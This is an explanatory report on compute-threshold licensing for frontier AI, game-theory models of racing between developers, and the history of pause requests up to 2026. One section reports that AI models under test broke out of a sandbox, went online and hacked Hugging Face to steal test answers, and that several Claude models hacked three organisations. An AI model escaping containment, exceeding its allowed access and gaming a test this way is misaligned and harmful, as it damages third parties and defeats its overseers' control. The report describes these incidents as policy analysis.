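# Compute-threshold licensing for frontier AI when a slowdown is hard to agree

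## What a compute-threshold licence is

A compute-threshold licence is a government permit that a developer would need before training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation, or "compute". Training below the threshold would not require a permit. A regulator could grant the permit, attach conditions, refuse it or later withdraw it. The idea entered public debate in 2023 as one response to the worry that the most capable models might help people build biological weapons, carry out destructive cyberattacks or escape human control.

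Compute-threshold licensing has since attracted interest as an alternative to a general slowdown. Companies and states that would like to slow down have reason to fear that a rival will not, and an agreement among all of them is hard to reach and hard to check. But the largest training runs need enormous amounts of specialised hardware, which few organisations have. A licence with a high enough threshold would bind only those few, so its supporters hope it could work with less cooperation than a slowdown needs.

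### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts these numbers step by step. A training run is the process of producing or substantially changing a model in this way. Developers usually start with pre-training, which gives the model general knowledge from a huge and varied body of data, and then refine it with smaller rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task.

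Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular model gives so many that inference can use far more compute in total than training did, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. A threshold on training does not cover inference.

Frontier AI developers use clusters, which are large groups of AI chips networked to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster more broadly, as any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if the machines are in different places. Developers normally keep the chips close together because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

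A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a chip. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. These totals are so large that they are written in scientific notation, where 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10^25. Raising a legal threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 changes only one digit in the law, but it exempts every run in that tenfold range.

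*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 20,000 such chips half a year, and longer in practice because no cluster keeps every chip at its rated speed. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models may well have taken more. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows tenfold in less than a year and a half, so others will soon be able to reach a threshold that only the leader can reach today.

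The total also depends on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning typically added only about 1% in the models they looked at, and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total instead includes compute from all the activities that improve a model before its release. This choice affects who falls under a rule more as developers put more compute into those later stages.

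### Five rules that can hang on a threshold

A threshold alone obliges nobody to do anything. It marks out which runs a rule covers, and lawmakers can attach rules of very different strength to the same number:

- A duty to notify. The developer tells a regulator about a run that it plans or has begun. The regulator learns of the run but gains no power to stop it.
- A duty to publish a safety plan. The developer states openly how it will test the model and what it will do if the tests go badly. The public can hold the company to the plan, but the company wrote it.
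- A licence. The developer has to ask first and wait for an answer, and the answer can be no.
- A cap. No run may exceed a given size, however careful the developer. Training goes on below the limit, which may rise on a schedule.
- A prohibition. Developers stop training new models of the covered kind altogether, for a fixed time (a pause) or indefinitely.

A licence's strength depends heavily on the regulator. If the regulator approves every application, the licence is a notification scheme with more paperwork, while refusing every application in effect caps compute at the threshold.

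A licence also differs from ordinary regulation backed by fines, because a company must get permission beforehand, as in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, sets out options of rising strictness. The mildest is voluntary standards and certification, which the researchers expect to fall short for the most capable models. Next come binding standards under a supervisory authority that canَ name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market after they break the rules, and then licensing.

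A government can license the development of a model, its release, or both, and can license either each activity or the company that carries it out. Licensing release has more familiar precedents than licensing development. A drug maker, for example, may experiment for years but needs approval to sell. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to start licensing at the development stage. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or staff can leak it. Companies use new models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A developer may never release some models to the general public because it wants only their output.

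Requiring permission at the development stage has fewer precedents than requiring it at later stages, but there are some. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. A development licence for AI might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

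The same paper proposes reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. It says that licensing the models available in 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warns that a regulator without enough expertise of its own may come to depend on the companies it oversees, and that regulation can entrench the leading firms.

### The case for regulating by compute

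A government that wants to influence AI development can act on only a few inputs. Sastry and colleagues list the technical ones as data, algorithms and compute, all of which depend on skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are published, anyone can copy them almost for free. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also information, so its owner can post it online and an intruder can steal it. Chips, however, are physical objects. Capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to others, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

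Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they fill big buildings and need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, the size that developers used to train the leading models of the time. But they add that a satellite image of a building does not show what its chips are computing, and that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant.

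The chips come from very few suppliers. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. They put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. Other designers also matter now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips together make up the large majority of the world's AI compute.

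Because so few companies sell AI chips, outsiders can estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to put the world stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick). Epoch AI also found that ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is more spread out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Much of the hardware is therefore used by organisations other than the few developers that proponents of a licence have in mind, though most of it may be doing other kinds of work.

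Heim and Koessler also identify some practical advantages. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, so a regulator can act before the model exists. The developer has a strong incentive to estimate carefully when the run costs many millions of dollars. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Developers gain little by using less compute to evade the threshold, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model.

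A compute threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups because they cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and trial runs. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two years.

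Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on how AI is used would not be enough. Running one copy of a trained model takes fairly little hardware, so a regulator could not find every copy, especially those held by thieves or hostile states. A single limited use could do wide harm if, for example, somebody used the model to design a pathogen and shared the design.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, more compute tends to go with fewer errors in a model's predictions, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each relationship is loose. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would receive closer scrutiny, and tests of its capabilities would then determine which precautions it needs. They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional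 duties.

That advice is hard to reconcile with a licence, which is among the most burdensome duties a threshold can trigger. A designer can reduce this conflict by setting the threshold very high, since Heim and Koessler themselves think stricter requirements call for more exclusive thresholds. The designer can also use compute only to determine who must apply, and have the regulator decide each application on evidence about the developer and the model. This works well enough for licences to release a model. Licences to train one are harder because nobody can test a model before it exists, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's security and procedures and extrapolate from earlier, smaller models. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers might learn to predict dangerous capabilities from data, algorithm and compute, but researchers could not yet do this.

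### Where the licensing idea came from

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, and asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work globally. Registration is a much weaker requirement than licensing. Altman went further at the hearing, where he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

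The compute threshold came up when Senator Jon Ossoff asked what such a law would cover. Altman answered that the easiest line to draw, though perhaps not the best, was the amount of compute that goes into a model, and that this threshold would have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents, but conceded that it would be harder to draw. Setting a threshold has involved this trade-off ever since, because compute is easier to measure than capability but less closely related to what people fear.

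The other witnesses were divided. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, favoured a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She saw no need for a new agency and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. Senator Cory Booker worried about how much power so few companies held. Altman replied that having few leading developers carried dangers but also meant there would be fewer to watch. Marcus thought this concentration risked oligarchy.

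Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two other founders of the company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It proposes an international authority for future systems far more capable than any that existed then. The authority would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and could inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The paper opposes licences and audits below a significant threshold.

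They also raise the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, which is closer to a cap than to a licence. They consider stopping altogether both risky and difficult. They write that it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Academic work followed in July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues suggested very large training compute as an initial way to identify the models that might need regulation. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the wider case for governing AI through compute, without endorsing any single policy. By mid-2024 there was a small literature on licensing itself. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites Guha and others on whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible, Smith on the legal considerations,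 and Carpenter on the pitfalls of requiring approval.

Industry enthusiasm faded sooner. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that the four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

### The claims behind a high threshold

The argument for a licence as a substitute for a slowdown depends on three claims. The first is that a high threshold would apply to few actors. Altman assumed this in 2023, and the high cost of the largest training runs supports it. But the price of compute keeps falling, and others own much of the world's hardware.

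The licence also works only if those few actors pose most of the danger. It would miss dangerous training runs if small, specialised models can do comparable harm, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge is possible, or if better methods let others match the leaders with far less compute.

The remaining claim is that governing a few developers takes less cooperation than slowing everyone down. Graham raised the difficulty with Altman at the first hearing, saying that China was doing AI research too and that the United States would "never quite get this right" without an answer to that. Altman agreed that the controls would need to have global effect, though a world organisation would not necessarily have to run them.

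## Game theory on why rivals do not slow down

Graham's worry about China is one case of a general problem among rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when fear that a rival will keep going is a good reason to race, and what would change that.

Suppose two equally strong AI developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, where higher is better. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

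| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows down, the developer gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. So racing is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to slow down still gains by breaking its own.

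If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the developer fears losing control of what it builds in a hurry, slowing down becomes the better reply to a rival that slows down, by 3 to 2. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The developer's better choice depends on how confident it is that the rival will slow down. If it puts that probability at q, slowing down is worth 3q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing down is therefore better only if q is more than one half.

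### Which game is the AI race?

The press often describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing view among AI developers that no laboratory could slow down alone. Developers in an assurance game would say the same thing, so this view does not show that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out which conditions separate the two games. They modelled two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. A country that speeds up alone is more likely to come first, but if either speeds up, both face a higher risk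 of catastrophe.

Suppose the winner of the race gets 10 and the loser 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. An extra 25% chance of gaining 8 is worth 2. If the added risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it lowers it by more, they are in an assurance game. Joint racing is stable even in the assurance game, because once one country speeds up, both already bear the risk and the other gains nothing by holding back.

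Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game. They think a prize large enough to give one state military dominance also makes the race more likely to cause war between great powers, loss of control over the AI or damage to liberal democracy. The argument depends on the danger growing with the prize. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, so in their model a larger prize pushes the countries towards a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that linking prize and risk could change the result.

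In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how bad states must think a catastrophe would be before they pause. In their model, a state that pauses runs no risk of losing control of its AI, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. If two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, their formulas make a joint pause stable once each state considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that figure were at least about 8.9. Between these values, the states are in an assurance game, in which each is willing to pause only if the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then does less to secure victory.

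Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards those thresholds, and cite opinion polls, open letters from scientists and the new public institutes for AI safety. These are evidence that concern has grown, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

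Public statements are also weak evidence of which game rivals are in. In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better if its rival slows down, so each has reason to call for joint restraint whether or not it would take part. Stronger evidence would be what a company or state did, or planned to do, once it was confident that its rival had stopped and could not see its own work. In an assurance game it would stop too, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on. The two sides may also see the stakes differently. If one is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and the other's best reply is to race as well, even if it would have preferred that both stop.

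### What a licence adds

Suppose a government requires a licence for large training runs. If a developer cheats by racing without one, the regulator catches it with probability p, and it loses L. In the first game, a developer that cheats while its rival complies gets 4 − pL on average. It would get 3 by complying, so it does better to comply if pL exceeds 1. If L is 2, the regulator has to catch more than half of all cheating developers. If L is 10, catching a little over one in ten is enough.

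The same condition covers a developer that expects its rival to cheat, since cheating is then worth 1 − pL and complying 0. A strong enough licence therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so developers need to believe the regulator will enforce the licence but don't need to trust each other. In the assurance game, even a weak licence helps. If pL is one half, a developer does better to comply once it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to comply, compared with more than 50% without a licence.

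A company can lose only what it has, however, and a fine will not deter a developer that expects its illegal model to make it too powerful to punish. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race among several teams with another kind of penalty. If a team's unsafe work comes to light, customers stop using its products, so the team earns nothing from them.

States have no regulator above them to impose L, so their usual threat is to start racing again. In the first game, a cheat whose rival finds out in time drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, so the chance of detection must exceed one third to deter cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, found almost the same threshold, 32%, in a fuller model of a leading state and a follower that agree to pause. Detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain. But at 32%, a state that cheats anyway escapes detection about two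 times in three, so a government that wanted real protection would need much closer monitoring.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.7 months, because both sides keep adding chips while their models stop improving. Deterring a faster breakout takes more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than either side gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

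A licensing agreement between states could have the same problem if it covered only training runs. Companies could keep buying chips for inference, and a state that later broke the agreement could use them for training.

### Why the number of rivals matters

Each party added to an agreement is one more that might cheat. If each party complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 66% with four parties (0.9^4) and 12% with 20 (0.9^20). For 20 parties to have a 66% chance of all complying, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.98.

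This arithmetic favours a high threshold, but it is only a rough guide. It counts any breach as a failure of the whole agreement, although some breaches would do little harm. It also assumes that the parties decide independently. In reality, news that one had cheated would push others to cheat too, while a competent inspectorate would make them all more reliable at once.

More competitors can also make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement to break. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.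 The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival's success at all, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater risk of disaster. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the range of skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

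The table below applies their formulas to a case with full enmity and a skill range of 2, so differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a highly skilled one that has no need to cut corners.

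The model makes strong assumptions. There is one race, the first AI determines the whole outcome, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make agreements, watch each other or respond. That last assumption is much of the reason information looks so harmful in the model.

### Races that continue over time

Real developers choose repeatedly, so they can punish each other for racing. Suppose the first game repeats, with a probability d of another round after each one. Both developers follow a strategy called a grim trigger, slowing down until one of them races and then racing for good. Continued slowing down earns a developer 3 in every round, while racing earns 4 once and 1 in each later round. The expected totals are 3/(1 − d) for slowing down and 4 + d/(1 − d) for racing, so slowing down is better if d is more than one third. Rivals who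 expect to meet again can therefore restrain each other without a regulator, provided each can see what the other has done.

Cooperation fails if both rivals know which round is the last. Neither can punish cheating in that round, so both will race in it. Because they will race then regardless, the threat of punishment has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

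Abraham and colleagues think the usual repeated-game model is misleading for AGI, because AGI's arrival would be a one-time event that ends the game. In their repeated version, countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI while they wait. When the prize for reaching AGI first outweighs the added risk, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and the returns from going slower are high in the meantime. An agreement would then become harder to keep as AGI came closer, when many people would most want one.

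Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that self-interest can lead firms to slow down. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the overall disaster rate is below 0.5, firms that respond only to current conditions cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above 1, constant racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible.

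The danger of a technology could therefore lead profit-seeking firms to restrain themselves without any law. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a new model only when a firm releases it, the firm can build a lasting lead before they react. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay before rivals find out makes joint restraint impossible. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but teams in their model can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to respond when a rival stops showing restraint. A licensing authority might get some of the benefit of openness and avoid some of the harm by inspecting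 the largest training runs without telling competitors how capable the models are.

There is a little evidence on how people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They had far less at stake than companies or states do, but Roussel and colleagues' model contains a similar case, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. This is a problem for a high threshold, because it binds the leaders and may exempt the competitors most tempted to cut corners.

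### Why companies may need a government

A company that wants to slow down has trouble making a promise its rivals can rely on, because its managers may change their minds or its investors may replace them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a voluntary limit on risk, checked by outside assessors. Companies could then reduce their risks step by step, much as players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the group calls this very fragile, because a single defector could send everyone back to racing. A licence would bind all domestic rivals at once, and no company could release itself from it.

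Even companies that trust each other might not be legally free to agree to slow down. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or develop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that it might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. An article in Lawfare pointed out that the fear of an investigation can also discourage cooperation.

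Existing procedures offer little reassurance. According to an analysis in Just Security, the general US guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in place, and advance review by the authorities often takes months. A statute that protects some joint research generally does not help either, because it calls for formal contracts that are poorly suited to fast-moving work.

Rivals do cooperate on narrower matters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Each company gains directly from that, but would give up a chance to get ahead in a joint slowdown. A licence required by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem with a joint slowdown, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with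 its competitors.

### The race between states

A domestic licence does not change the game between states, because foreign developers face neither its inspections nor its penalties. A country that restrains its own companies therefore slows down alone. How much this harms the country depends largely on how far ahead it is. The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic limits could give the United States about a year of extra time at most if China did not follow, while an international agreement could give years or decades.

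Some domestic rules could increase the danger worldwide. Gan simulated a limit on the monthly risk that the leading country's developers may create. The limit cut the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but the worldwide chance rose from 80% to 97% with a foreign rival still racing. The limit slowed the leader late, when AI was most dangerous, and let the unrestrained rival catch up. A rule that kept most compute for customers and safety research throughout cut the worldwide chance to 41%.

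These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Several of Gan's main inputs, including the 75%, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the two sources are not independent. Gan did not simulate a compute threshold, but a very high one would also take effect late.

### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Gan writes that the values chosen for national survival and for control of the technology are not based on evidence. Yet lowering one payoff from 4 to 2 turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The models can show which conclusions follow from which beliefs about the stakes, but not what the stakes are or what governments believe about them.

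These models also treat each state as a single player with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues note that governments have elections to win, which can lead them to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A company's managers, staff and investors may also want different things.

In Gan's model, mutual restraint is an equilibrium once both states have accepted enough monitoring to deter cheating, but joint racing remains one too. Which one they reach depends on factors outside the model, such as their history with each other and how well their leaders communicate.

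None of these models includes a training-compute threshold. The condition that pL must exceed 1 assumes that dangerous development breaks the rule. But a dangerous training run below the threshold would not break the rule, so even a perfect inspector would find no violation.

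## What happened when people asked for a slowdown

Nobody knows the payoffs that decide whether rivals will slow down together, but there is a record of how companies and governments responded when asked to. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter wanted companies to stop immediately, while the most prominent request in 2026 was for the means to slow down later, which is much easier for a company to support.

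### The six-month pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Elon Musk and a group of AI experts urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols, according to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). They also wanted independent regulators to make sure future systems were safe.

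No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted, but probably not because of them. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He also said he disagreed with the letter's approach and preferred requiring models to meet safety standards over waiting a fixed period. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it, so its next large training run may have been some way off anyway.

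Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and reported in December that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most of the tests it had used. So during the six months, at least one leading company was training the kind of system the letter covered. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. This added a competitor, though he did not strictly break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4.

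Companies that ignored the letter faced no penalty, and any that paused would have had no way to check whether their rivals had paused too. There was also no agreed way to measure, before training a system, whether it would be "more powerful than GPT-4". A compute-threshold licence would set a measurable cutoff and a penalty, so the letter's failure is evidence against relying on requests, but weak evidence about whether companies would obey an enforceable rule.

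### Anthropic's call and the OpenAI escape

In 2026 the leading companies began to raise the subject themselves. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, Axios reported. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and fear that each generation could build the next faster than people can understand or control.

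Anthropic wanted a mechanism that would cover everyone and did not announce a pause of its own. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable for several weeks that summer, but only because the company had to comply with US export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders concerned access to finished models, which is easier for a government to observe than training, but within weeks they had an effect that no open letter had achieved.

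An accident then gave the warnings a concrete example. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with their guardrails removed, in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. On one test, the models broke out of the sandbox, got online and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI did not notice for several days. Anthropic then searched for similar cases and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

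Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, an issue of his AI newsletter, took this to mean at least a partial halt. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. This is the clearest case of a leading developer slowing down, and it happened without any agreement that rivals would do the same. But the halt looks like a response to a particular failure, and it does not show that OpenAI would accept a lasting loss of ground to its rivals.

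The episode also showed that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping a voluntary promise when the company itself judges whether the promise applies. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan writes that several outside experts thought the escape might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had.

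### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

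The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Others wanted much more, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately broad enough for people to sign whatever their view of the risks, so the signatures measure support for being able to slow down, not for slowing down.

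The count on the first day was 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous, in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that evening. It soon reached 1,224. Mowshowitz reproduces a breakdown for three companies, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
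| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn totals include people who have nothing to do with research. They also understate the support among senior staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a licensing requirement would bind such a company whether or not it agreed.

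OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, but endorsing a future option did not commit them to anything. OpenAI wrote that development might become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help build the tools. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, so its endorsement was not an independent judgement on what its employees had written. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, "which I think is in everyone's interest".

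### Critics, and a request to the companies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly over whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The signatories hoped to spend part of any extra time developing security measures, but Soares doubted that these would work against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with parts of this but defended the vague wording, since blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures.

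Other critics suspected the signatories' motives, thinking that the companies wanted rules to keep competitors out or were advertising how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. His reply addresses the charge of bad faith but not the economic worry, because a rule supported for honest reasons can still protect the leading companies.

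Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised a related objection in the Wall Street Journal around the same time. He called it dangerous to think that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". The objection also applies to a high-threshold licence. Zuckerberg did not speak for everyone at Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the statement.

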